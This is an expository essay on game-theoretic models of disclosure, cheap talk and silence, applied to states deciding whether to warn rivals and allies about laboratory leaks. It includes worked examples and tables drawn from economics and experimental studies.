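If the defender cannot prove its strength, a minor attack is worth 1.5 to the attacker on average, compared with 1 for no attack and 0.5 for a major one. The attacker therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak. If proof is possible, a strong defender reveals its strength, which deters the attack and raises the defender's payoff to 3. The attacker concludes that a silent defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

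A strong defender gains 1 from disclosure and a weak one loses 12. A defender that does not yet know its own strength would therefore prefer to bind itself to silence. Mattsson and colleagues point out that without a binding commitment the silence is not credible, because a defender that turns out to be strong gains by disclosing. A state that cannot predict its own safety record might oppose a notification regime for the same reason, even if it has nothing to hide now.

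The harm from disclosure depends on the share of defenders that are strong. With the same payoffs, if fewer than a quarter are strong, the attacker launches a major attack whenever it cannot tell strong defenders from weak ones. Proof of strength then spares the strong from that attack and leaves the weak no worse off. If more than two-thirds are strong, the attacker can leave all silent defenders alone, and the strong gain nothing by disclosing. Disclosure by the strong leaves the weak worse off only when the share is between these limits.

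The example also assumes a receiver that exploits weakness. A neighbour that wanted to keep the cattle virus out of its own herds might instead send engineers if it discovered a badly run laboratory. Exposure would then bring the weak state help (H), and the average could rise.

### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game in which senders and receivers also stated their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

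A little naivety is enough to stop the last step of the unraveling. Suppose that one in three importers takes a silent laboratory to be average, at 2.5, while the others correctly infer grade 1. Silence then earns the grade 1 state an average rating of 1.5, so it strictly prefers to hide. The grade 2 state still discloses, and would hide only if at least half of the importers were naive. The better laboratories therefore prove their grades even to a fairly gullible audience, but the most dangerous one, which the neighbours most need to know about, stays silent.

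Governments rarely get the repeated feedback that might teach them to be more suspicious. Serious accidents are uncommon, and governments may wait decades to learn what a rival hid, if they ever do. But intelligence analysts may start out closer to the theory's predictions than most participants in an experiment, because their job is to be suspicious. They could also be too suspicious and infer a hidden accident whenever a rival reports none.

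Smith notes that company managers often volunteer bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do. The possible reasons he lists include a wish to build a reputation for openness and fear of lawsuits over late disclosure. A government may also care about its reputation, but it has much less to fear from lawsuits.

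## From 1982: warnings that cannot be checked

Unraveling depends on proof, and a state whose laboratory filter has just failed may have none it can share in time. Its officials telephone the neighbouring government and say a small amount of virus has escaped. The neighbour cannot visit the laboratory but must decide within hours how many herds to vaccinate and whether to close the border. The call is cheap talk, since the state gives up nothing by making it and it may be false.

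*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into models of verifiable evidence, which began with Grossman and Milgrom, and models in which senders can say anything they like. Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced the standard model of the second kind in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

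### Why nobody believes an exact figure

In the model, the severity of the leak ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst case), with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses a response on the same scale, from doing nothing to closing the border and vaccinating every herd. Its best response equals the severity, and its loss is the square of the difference between its response and the severity. The sender always prefers a response 0.05 weaker than the receiver's best one, because closed borders hurt its exports. This gap is the bias, b.

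Suppose the receiver believed every figure the sender reported. A sender whose leak has a severity of 0.60 wants a response of 0.55, so it would report 0.55. A receiver that recognized the understatement would add 0.05 to every report, and the sender would then report 0.50. Each further correction would lead the sender to understate by more, so the figures would never settle.

A sender that would misstate an exact figure may still report a broad category truthfully, because the only lie available is a big one. Suppose the sender can choose between "minor", "serious" and "grave", and the receiver answers with responses of 0.267, 0.700 and 0.933 respectively. A sender whose accident has a severity of 0.60 still wants a response of 0.55. "Serious" brings a response that is 0.15 too strong, but "minor" brings one that is 0.283 too weak, which would leave the virus spreading through the sender's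 own herds as well. The sender therefore truthfully reports "serious".

Each boundary between categories must fall where the sender does equally well with either word, so the response the sender wants there must lie halfway between the receiver's two responses. The receiver answers each category with its midpoint. If the category below the boundary t has width w and the one above has width v, the midpoints are t − w/2 and t + v/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (v − w)/4. The sender at t wants the response t − b, so w = v + 4b.

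With a bias of 0.05, each category must be 0.2 wider than the one above it. Three categories fill the scale exactly, with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 from the top down and cut-offs at 0.533 and 0.867. A fourth would not fit, because the widths would add up to 1.2 even if the top category had no width. If the sender wants a stronger response instead, the widths increase up the scale and the cut-offs are 0.133 and 0.467.

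*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) states that, in this uniform case, N messages can survive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. When the bias b is 0.25 or more, not even two messages can survive, so the sender conveys nothing. The last column of the table compares the receiver's average loss with its loss if it heard nothing and always chose a response of 0.5.

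| Bias | Most messages that can survive | Share of the receiver's loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |

Silence can be one of these messages. A state with a bias of 0.05 towards weaker responses needs to telephone its rival only about leaks in the two upper categories. The rival can take a year without a call to mean "minor", which covers anything from no leak to one of severity 0.533.

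The sender also loses when its reports are imprecise. If it could bind itself to report exact figures, the receiver would match its response to the severity, and the sender's loss would be the bias squared, or 0.0025. With three categories, its average loss is about 0.018, about seven times as much. A government would therefore gain from making its figures checkable, or from credibly committing not to shade them, even though the receiver would then respond somewhat more strongly than the government wants.

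### Playing down an accident, playing up a danger

A state that wants to limit sanctions plays down its accidents, which makes some of its words much more precise than others. "Grave" covers only the top 13 percent of the severity scale, while "minor" covers more than half. The receiver therefore learns a good deal from an admission against the sender's interest but very little from reassurance.

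The pattern reverses when a state warns of a danger in order to slow a rival. Suppose both states study the same family of viruses, and one warns that a certain experiment is far more dangerous than anyone thought. The rival suspects that the sender wants it to stop work, much as rival laboratories may suspect that warnings about AI are inflated. With a bias of 0.05, "minor" is the precise word and "grave" covers every severity from 0.467 upwards. The rival responds to "grave" as if the severity were 0.733, even if it is actually 1. A state that has discovered a real catastrophe cannot get an adequate response by talking, because it would use the same word for a hazard half as bad.

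The size of the bias depends largely on how far the sender shares the harm. Suppose the sender loses c for each unit of response, through lost trade, and loses k times the squared error when the response misjudges the hazard. If r is the response and s the severity, its payoff is

−k(r − s)² − cr,

and the response it likes best is s − c/(2k). The bias is therefore c/(2k). With c at 0.1 and k at 1, it is 0.05 and three messages survive. If k is 5, because the virus threatens the sender's herds as badly as anyone's, the bias falls to 0.01 and seven messages survive. If k is 0.2, because the prevailing wind carries everything over the border, the bias is 0.25 and the receiver should ignore whatever the sender says about severity.

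Shared exposure does less to deter a sender from exaggerating a danger. A state that exaggerates a leak at home loses trade when others overreact, but it may lose nothing by frightening its rival into abandoning a safe experiment. Shared exposure deters that kind of exaggeration only if the rival's excessive caution also harms the sender, for instance because the sender has promised to stop its own work whenever the rival does.

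All of this assumes that the receiver knows the direction and size of the sender's bias. A government that reports an accident in a field where it also wants its rival to slow down has reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, and its bias may differ from one listener to the next. Spying may not solve this problem. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) modeled a receiver with its own imperfect information and found that this information can make the sender's messages less informative. One plausible reason is that exaggerating is less risky for a sender that expects the receiver's own information to moderate the response.

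### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, which *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) describes as one where no information passes and the receiver does what it would have done anyway. If the receiver ignores every call, the sender has no reason to choose its words according to the facts, and the receiver is then right to ignore them.

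This equilibrium exists even when the bias is zero. Two states with exactly the same interest in stopping a cattle virus can still fail to communicate if each expects the other to treat the hotline as a propaganda channel. Milgrom dismissed a similar outcome in his sales game because it would require ignoring evidence, but that reason does not apply here because an unverifiable call provides no evidence.

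Economists usually concentrate on the most informative equilibrium, partly because both sides do better in it on average. That is reasonable for a firm and its adviser, who talk every week and can agree on what their words mean. Between enemies, the babbling equilibrium seems at least as likely, and a long record of false statements, which models of reputation address, would make it more likely. A notification regime could help even without the power to inspect or punish. If governments agree in advance on what "serious" means and who will receive the warnings, each has some reason to expect the other to listen.

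### Talk between states that fear each other

A warning about an accident often comes with a claim about intentions, such as that the virus was for vaccine research and the programme is not expanding. The receiver cannot check this either, and it has to decide whether to expand its own programme in case the claim is false. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two states in this position and found that talk can sometimes prevent an arms race that would otherwise be certain.

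*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) restates the model with all costs equally likely, which allows a worked example. Two states each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that holds back while the other builds loses 72. A state that builds pays a cost between 0 and 48, which only it knows, and gains 1 if the other holds back.

Only a state with a cost below 1 wants to build regardless of what the other does, and the chance that a rival is such a state is 1 in 48. All others would prefer that neither side built. But a state with a cost of 2 will also build, because a 1 in 48 chance of losing 72 is worse for it than the net cost of building, and the same is true of every state with a cost up to about 2.5. Once those states build, holding back is riskier, so states with costs up to 4.7 build as well, then those with costs up to 7.9. After eight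 rounds of this reasoning, every state builds.

In the next version of the game, both states say "Dove" or "Hawk" before they choose. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which some states say "Hawk", even though every state wants the other side to hold back.

| Cost of building | Share of states | Says | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1/8 | Dove | builds |
| 6 to 12 | 1/8 | Hawk | holds back only if the other also said Hawk |
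| 12 to 48 | 3/4 | Dove | holds back only if the other also said Dove |

The states in the middle row say "Hawk" because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. For a state with a cost of 9, saying "Hawk" gives an average payoff of −7.9, since it avoids building one time in eight and otherwise builds alongside its rival. Saying "Dove" and building regardless gives −8.3. Saying "Dove" and then trusting a rival that also said "Dove" gives −10.1, because one state in eight is a false dove. When these moderately tough states identify themselves, fewer tough states remain among the doves, so the peaceful majority can trust one another.

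In this example, neither side builds in 58 percent of pairings, compared with none before. In another 19 percent, a false dove arms against a peaceful state that believed it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as the gain from building alone shrinks, along with the share of states that would build regardless. The chance falls slowly, however. With the other numbers unchanged, peace in 81 percent of pairings requires that only about one state in 380 would build regardless.

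Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an insincere dovish strategy, and the 1963 test ban treaty as a case where both sides may have been sincere. These examples illustrate the types, but they cannot show that governments reasoned as they do in the model.

The result depends on several assumptions. Each side's best reply to building must be to build, and most states' best reply to restraint must be to hold back. If the gain from moving first is large, each side wants to arm regardless of what the other does, and talk is useless. Each state's costs must also be unrelated to the other's, and each government must act as a single decision-maker. The result does not cover false alarms. Baliga and Sjöström write that cheap talk cannot be the solution if a leak looks like an attack and the danger lies in a faulty warning system.

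The feature of Baliga and Sjöström's model that matters most for accident warnings is that both sides talk and both sides act. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) let only one side speak in a similar game and find that costless messages convey nothing under their standard assumptions. Messages become informative only when they carry a cost that differs between peaceful and aggressive senders. Baliga and Sjöström's result therefore gives little support to a lone telephone call about a failed filter. It would better fit an emergency meeting at which both governments state their intentions before deciding anything.

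Third parties can use the same channel to do harm. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2011 account, a provocateur with no power over either side can deepen their fear through cheap talk alone, as a hostile ally might by insisting that the leak came from a weapons test. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested both claims in the laboratory. Communication between the two players reduced the choices that lead to an arms race, even where theory predicted that an arms race was certain without it. Recommendations from a third party had no statistically significant effect.

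### Whether people tell more truth than they should

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that laboratory senders revealed more of the truth than Crawford and Sobel's model allows, and that receivers relied on their messages more than the model allows. They also confirmed that less information passes when interests diverge, and average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among participants in Taiwan.

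It matters whether this comes from honesty or miscalculation, because only honesty would be likely to persist in a foreign ministry. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two. A sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could report it, misreport it or say that it was "either". Given the payoffs, the receiver should learn nothing in equilibrium and earn 50, but receivers earned 57.56 on average, out of a possible 80.

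When the colour was green, and the truth went against the sender's interest, senders told the truth in only 4 percent of messages. They lied in 43 percent and said "either" in 53 percent. The vague answer usually revealed the colour anyway, because senders who saw blue almost always said "blue", and 92 percent of "either" messages came from senders who had seen green. Similarly, a ministry that normally issues prompt denials gives its neighbours reason to suspect an accident when it says instead that it is "looking into reports". Participants also explained their choices to a teammate, which let Lafky and colleagues compare what senders did with what they expected of receivers. Most truthful messages were the most profitable choice given those expectations. Senders' truthfulness in a separate task without an opponent predicted little about their behaviour in the game.

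Candour that depends on expectations can disappear when those expectations change. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private motives addressed the same receiver and exaggerated more over time.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight AI language models play the sender. In ordinary runs, the models mostly reported the true severity plus their own bias, which a receiver familiar with the pattern can subtract. The models therefore revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Vagueness would not have helped them in this set-up, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages. The result is therefore only weak evidence of what they would do against an opponent that adapts.

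### How many levels a severity scale can use

If governments report on their word alone, refining a scale of three or four levels may add nothing, even though engineers can measure more precisely and negotiators may want a finer scale. With a bias of 0.05, three levels already convey all the information the receiver can believe. A ten-level scale would need a bias below about 0.006. Under any larger bias, states would use some of the levels interchangeably or not at all.

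The severity levels should also be unequal in width. Suppose a treaty divides severity into equal thirds and the sender's bias is 0.05 towards weaker responses. A state with a leak of 0.35 should report "serious" and receive a response of 0.5. It wants 0.30, which is closer to the 0.167 it would get by reporting "minor", so it understates the leak. The receiver learns that "minor" covers somewhat more than the bottom third and responds to it more strongly, which tempts states with still worse leaks to report "minor" too. The boundaries drift upwards until they reach 0.533 and 0.867, wherever the treaty set them. A drafter who expects understatement would do better to begin with a broad bottom level and a narrow top one.

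The International Nuclear Event Scale has seven levels. If neighbours had only a government's word to go on, all seven could be credible only with a bias below about 0.012. But neighbours can measure fallout, so a government's rating of a large nuclear accident is only partly cheap talk. Leaks of a cattle virus or a failure inside a computer system may leave outsiders much less to measure, and fewer levels would then be credible. The exact numbers also assume that all severities are equally likely. Small accidents are surely more common than disasters, which would move the cut-offs between levels but still not make exact reports credible.

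Reports could be more detailed if the sender's government had a little internal discipline. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) studies senders who report against a private standard, such as an internal checklist score, and face some penalty for departing from it. Even a tiny penalty permits an equilibrium in which the receiver learns almost everything, but only because senders inflate their reports enormously, and they can end up worse off than if they had said nothing useful. The paper also compares words alone with words accompanied by such a score. Words alone work better for both sides when their interests are close, but the combination works better when interests diverge moderately. Two wary rivals might therefore agree on three severity levels and ask each other to attach the score that the laboratory's own safety officers gave the accident.

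## 1983 to 1988: why silence survives when nobody is sure an accident happened

Besides proof, unraveling assumes that disclosing does the sender no harm beyond the effect of the news itself, and that the sender certainly has something to disclose. Otherwise, the rival can't conclude that silence means the worst news. In the 1980s, accounting researchers trying to explain why company managers withhold so much found that dropping either assumption leaves some senders silent. For accidents, the doubt about whether there is anything to disclose matters more, because no accident happens in most years.

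### When proof is costly

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983, a year after Boyan Jovanovic published a similar model. Suppose that each state with a virus laboratory knows its safety grade, which can now be anything from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), with every value equally likely. As before, the state's payoff is the grade its rival attributes to it. Proving the grade reduces this payoff by c, perhaps because the inspectors would see secret work.

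In equilibrium, states prove their grades only above some threshold T. A state at the threshold gets T − c if it proves its grade. If it stays silent, it gets T/2, the average grade of the silent states. These two payoffs must be equal, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, grades below 0.2 stay hidden. If c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.6, so even a state whose laboratory has an above-average grade of 0.55 stays silent. If c is 0.5 or more, no state discloses.

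The states gain nothing on average from disclosing. The rival's ratings are right on average, so the mean rating is 0.5 however many states disclose, and those that disclose also bear the burden of doing so. Smith points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose.

The threshold can also change over time. Zhu's slides on the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggest that the cost may fall as information ages, which could explain why firms report some figures late. If a state closes its virus programme and c falls from 0.1 to 0.05, laboratory grades between 0.1 and 0.2 are disclosed too. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, recounts Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls when the sender's information is more precise, because withholding precise information does the sender more harm.

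Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that every sender may disclose even when disclosure is costly. On a scale that stops at 0, a state near the bottom gains little by separating itself from the few states below it, so even a small cost can keep it silent. But if there is no worst case, and disasters become rarer at a steady rate as they get worse, the average of everything worse than a state's own condition is always the same distance below it. In one of their examples that distance is 1, so every sender discloses if disclosure costs less than 1. Laboratory accidents may well have a long tail of this kind. If so, cost alone explains less of the silence about them than the uniform example suggests.

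### Doubt about whether the sender knows anything

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

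To apply it to the laboratories, suppose that proof is free again but that a government knows its grade only with probability p, because many governments have never tested their filters. A government that does not know its grade cannot prove its ignorance. Let t be the grade below which informed governments stay silent. The silent states then form two groups. A share 1 − p of all states know nothing, and their average grade is 1/2. A share pt know their grade and hide it, and their average is t/2. The rival attributes the average of both groups to any silent state, and a state with grade t must do equally well by disclosing or hiding, so

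t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p.

| Chance that a state knows its grade (p) | Grades that stay hidden | States that stay silent | Silent states that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

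The threshold is how bad a laboratory's condition must be for a government that knows about it to stay silent. When half of all governments know their laboratories' grades, those with laboratories in the worst 41 percent can stay silent and pass for governments that don't know. When 99 in 100 know, those in the worst 9 percent still can. Reducing the share that don't know another hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, would lower the threshold only to about 1 percent.

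A high disclosure cost can keep a state with a better-than-average laboratory silent, but doubt alone cannot, because a silent state's rating never exceeds 0.5. Together, doubt and cost raise the disclosure threshold more than either does alone. With p at 0.9 and a disclosure cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the doubt alone and 0.20 for the cost alone.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as a single disclosure cost that only the sender knows. A sender with no information has an infinite cost. Letting the cost vary from firm to firm can explain why managers volunteer bad news, which the classic models cannot explain. In 19,060 yearly observations of firms that could publish earnings forecasts, the estimated costs vary widely and are negative for about a third of firms, meaning that disclosure would have benefited them.

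Governments probably differ as much. One may badly need vaccine while another has little beef to export, and a rival can only guess at this. The estimates assume that the cost of disclosure is unrelated to how bad the news is. That seems wrong for accidents, since a worse leak brings a longer trade ban. Bertomeu and colleagues show that their data cannot be used to estimate the costs if they depend on how bad the news is.

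### Nobody can prove that nothing happened

In all of these models, senders with good news can prove it. A state can prove the bad news that an accident happened, but not the good news that none did. After a leak, it can hand over virus samples and the broken filter. If there was no leak, it can open the records of one laboratory, but a leak could have happened at another, or someone could have altered the records.

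*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes evidence in terms of which senders can imitate which others. A state that has had an accident can imitate one that has not by saying nothing, and the state without an accident cannot prove that it had none. Unraveling began with the safest laboratory, which made the others look worse by proving its grade. Here the safest states have no such proof, so the chain of inferences never starts.

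The more of its accidents a state discloses, the more innocent its silence looks, as the earlier calculation for the cattle virus showed. So without other evidence, a rival that hears nothing should never put the chance of an accident above the accident rate. In the cattle example, a state that warns loses 50 (S + I) from the rival's response. If accidents happen in only 1 percent of years and the rival responds to silence in proportion to its suspicion, a state that hides an accident loses at most 0.5 from that response. Such a small loss gives it almost no reason to warn, so the reasons have to come from help (H) and the risk of punishment (dF).

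Silence is harder to sustain once an outside sign shows that an accident has happened. If sick cattle appear across the border and the virus can only have come from the laboratory, the rival knows there was a leak and is unsure only of its size. A state whose leak was small can prove that, so silence suggests a large one, and unraveling can begin among states that had leaks.

But releasing reassuring evidence late can expose earlier concealment, as Kwon describes for firms. If investors learn of bad news on their own and managers then reveal that it is less bad than feared, the managers show that they had been withholding it. Likewise, if a ministry answered the first reports of sick cattle with week-old test results showing that very little virus had escaped, it would calm the neighbours about the leak but also prove that it had known for a week. If the penalty for concealment is large enough,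 the ministry will keep the results to itself.

Some states that have had no accident may not want to clear their names. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that refuses arms inspections so that a big power cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. The ambiguity partly substitutes for having the weapons. Iraq seems to have kept its enemies uncertain this way in the early 1990s, when it had such weapons, and in the late 1990s, when it did not. A state that turns inspectors away after a rumoured leak may therefore be hiding an accident, its weapons, or the fact that it has none.

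### When the rival may already know

The sender may also be unsure what its rival knows. The rival may have learned of the accident from a spy or an intercepted call and kept quiet to protect the source. In that case it already has the secrets that a warning would give away. If the sender in the cattle example puts the chance of this at one half, the expected inference cost falls from 20 to 10. F falls from 100 to 90, since public discovery would also reveal less. A warning is then worthwhile once d reaches 0.28 instead of 0.35. A government that wants to hear about its rival's accidents could therefore hint that it already knows a lot, though its intelligence service will worry about what the hint reveals.

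Models of firms show that outside information can also reduce disclosure. *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) models investors who receive news about a firm without knowing whether it is accurate or pure noise. If managers must decide whether to disclose before the news arrives, they disclose less than they would without it. A manager with poor results loses little by staying silent. If the news is accurate, investors learn roughly what the manager would have told them, and if it is noise, they may think the manager knew nothing. But the effect can be small. In the laboratory example, with p at 0.5 and a report that is accurate half the time, the threshold for disclosure rises from 0.41 to 0.43.

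News that has already arrived makes more difference. With the same probabilities, a report that puts the laboratory's grade at 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.22, while a report of 0.8 raises it to 0.57. So a state with a true grade of 0.3 would prove it to correct an alarming rumour but would leave a flattering one uncorrected. The rival should trust the flattering rumour less, because a government that knew its laboratory's grade was 0.8 would have proved it.

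By the same reasoning, a state that has had a small leak has a motive to disclose it when rumours describe a large one. This does not help a state falsely accused of a leak, because it still cannot prove that none occurred.

Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, assume that outside news is more likely to be accurate when the manager is informed. This fits accidents well, since a report of a leak can be right only if there was a leak. Here too, managers who expect news disclose less. There is also no longer a clean threshold, because managers with middling information disclose it at random, more often the better it is. Frenkel and colleagues note that investors need not end up less informed, because they also have the news. That helps a neighbour with herds to vaccinate less, because it needs the information within days and may get it from a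 satellite only after the virus has spread.

In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) find that the effect of investors' private information on disclosure depends on why the manager might stay silent. When investors doubt whether the manager knows anything, more precise private information leads to more disclosure, provided it is already fairly precise, because investors can better tell concealment from ignorance. When they are sure that the manager knows but disclosure is very costly, more precise information leads to less disclosure, because a firm just good enough to consider paying for disclosure is better than most silent firms and can rely on investors to notice.

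Banerjee and colleagues also find that more public information can lead firms to disclose more, contrary to the usual view that it discourages disclosure. This can happen when disclosure is costly and investors' private information is precise, because the public information makes investors rely less on what they know privately.

For rival states, this suggests that better surveillance leads to more warnings when the main obstacle is doubt about whether an accident happened, and possibly fewer when it is secrecy. But none of these models includes a penalty for concealment. Surveillance that can expose a hidden accident also raises d, and if the penalty is large, that effect probably outweighs the others.

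### Giving safe states something to show

Silence would become informative again if states without accidents could prove it. Suppose that every laboratory has a sealed sensor that records the air pressure at its filters, and that each government sends its neighbours the log once a year. A laboratory that has had a leak cannot produce a clean log. But sensors break, so some laboratories without a leak cannot produce one either. If accidents happen in 1 percent of years and a share f of the safe laboratories fail to produce a clean log,

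P(accident, given no clean log) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99f).

| Safe laboratories without a clean log (f) | Chance that a missing log hides an accident |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

A missing log probably hides an accident only if sensor failures are about as rare as laboratory accidents. The rarer the accidents, the more reliable the sensors must be. If accidents happened once in a thousand years and sensors failed once in a hundred years, the chance that a missing log hid an accident would again be 9 percent.

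A less demanding option is a routine declaration, in which each government states every three months that it has had no accident. Alone, this is cheap talk, because a government that is hiding an accident can sign the same form. But someone would then have to sign a lie rather than say nothing, which may make a penalty easier to justify if the accident comes out. Someone in the capital would also have to ask the laboratories, which raises the probability p that the government knows whether an accident has happened. In Dye's model, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the disclosure threshold from 0.24 to 0.09. However, officials who must declare everything they know may arrange to know less, for example by leaving the filters untested.

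Inspectors can certify what a government cannot prove by itself, at least for the laboratories they are allowed to enter. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) discusses a model in which the sender chooses its own test and can then pretend that the test was inconclusive. A state that hires its own inspectors could do the same. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to report directly to the neighbours, which makes it harder for the state to keep other secrets from those neighbours and so raises I.

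Even a good inspection system may leave governments unsure what to do. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* argues that a more reliable system makes suspicious evidence more trustworthy but also deters violations, which makes it less likely that the other side is guilty. Suppose that 20 percent of silent states are hiding an accident, and that inspectors raise the alarm about 90 percent of the guilty states and 10 percent of the innocent ones. An alarm then means a 69 percent chance of a hidden accident. A better system might raise the alarm about 95 percent of the guilty states and 5 percent of the innocent ones, and deter enough concealment that only 5 percent of silent states are hiding an accident. It would miss fewer accidents and accuse fewer innocent states, but an alarm would now mean only a 50 percent chance of a hidden accident. A government that insists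 on near certainty before it acts would ignore the better system's alarms.

Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure can return even without new evidence, if senders can make a large enough public sacrifice. A state with no accident to report might close its laboratory for three months. The sacrifice has to be at least as large as what a guilty state would gain by copying it, so the innocent state ends up no better off than one that has admitted an accident. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would settle on such an arrangement. An innocent state could sacrifice much less by choosing a gesture that hurts the guilty more than the innocent. For example, it could let the neighbour's vets test cattle along the border. This would do little harm to a state with healthy herds, but it would not reveal a leak that had not yet reached the herds.

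## 1989 to 1990: one warning, two audiences

In most of the models so far, the sender has one receiver. But a leak near a border may threaten an ally's cattle as well as a rival's, and both governments hear a public warning. The ally will close its border for a while and send vaccine. The rival learns that the sender's army is busy enforcing a quarantine, and may use the opportunity to seize a disputed valley.

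*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) contains the simplest model of this problem. The sender knows which of two things is true (here, whether a leak has happened) and makes a claim that neither receiver can check. Each receiver then picks one of two actions and wants its action to fit the truth. The ally sends vaccine or carries on as usual, and the rival seizes the valley or leaves it alone.

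### Three ways a second listener matters

Each number in the next three tables is the sender's gain when a receiver believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the sender would rather deceive that receiver. In private, the sender can be honest with a receiver only if both of that receiver's numbers are positive. In public, it must tell both receivers the same thing, so only the sums of their numbers matter, and neither sum may be negative.

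In the first case, the ally's help is worth much more to the sender than the valley.

| Sender's gain from the truth | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 30 | 20 |
| Rival | −10 | 10 |
| Both, in public | 20 | 30 |

If the sender spoke only to the rival, it would deny every leak, so the rival would ignore what it said. In public, a false denial would save the valley (worth 10) but lose the ally's help (worth 30). The sender therefore tells the truth in public, and the rival can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

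In the second case, the ally is so generous that the sender wants it to believe there is a leak even when there is none.

| Sender's gain from the truth | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 20 | −10 |
| Rival | −10 | 20 |
| Both, in public | 10 | 10 |

In private, the sender would always report a leak to the ally and always deny one to the rival, so neither would believe it. When it addresses both publicly, the two temptations offset each other and it does best by telling the truth, an effect called mutual discipline. Talk fails in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model of conflict because every type of sender wants the same reaction from its only listener, and mutual discipline removes that obstacle.

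In the third case, the rival would do far more damage.

| Sender's gain from the truth | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 20 | 20 |
| Rival | −50 | 20 |
| Both, in public | −30 | 40 |

The sender would tell the ally the truth in private but deny a leak in public, so the ally learns nothing from its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that summit meetings work this way, and that making every statement public might leave only posturing. They expect the sender to inform the ally privately, which is safe only if the ally can keep a secret. If the rival otherwise assumes that nothing happened, the sender gains 20 by telling the ally but loses 50 if the secret gets out, so it should tell the ally only if the chance of that is below 0.4.

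Farrell and Gibbons also prove that a sender with reason to be honest with each receiver in private has reason to be honest with both in public. This result assumes only two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three possible truths, a sender may have reason to be honest in private but not in public. Farrell and Gibbons's model also assumes that neither receiver cares what the other does, which is doubtful here because an ally that sends troops to help with the quarantine makes the valley harder to seize.

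A sender that could speak credibly in public may still prefer not to. In the second case, suppose the ally sends vaccine whenever it is in doubt, because a missed leak would harm it more than a wasted shipment, while the rival moves only when it is fairly sure. The sender then gets 20 if it reveals nothing, whether or not there was a leak, and 10 if it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who keeps two candidates for a promotion by not telling them which will get it. A state in this position would resist a public notification regime even though its notices would be believable.

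### Whether listeners notice each other

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the model on 48 Princeton students. In the game of mutual discipline, senders told the truth in 94 percent of public messages, compared with 43 and 63 percent when they addressed each receiver alone. A sender whose messages reveal nothing would match the truth half the time. Adding a hostile listener reduced truth-telling from 97 percent to 80 percent, a smaller fall than the theory predicts.

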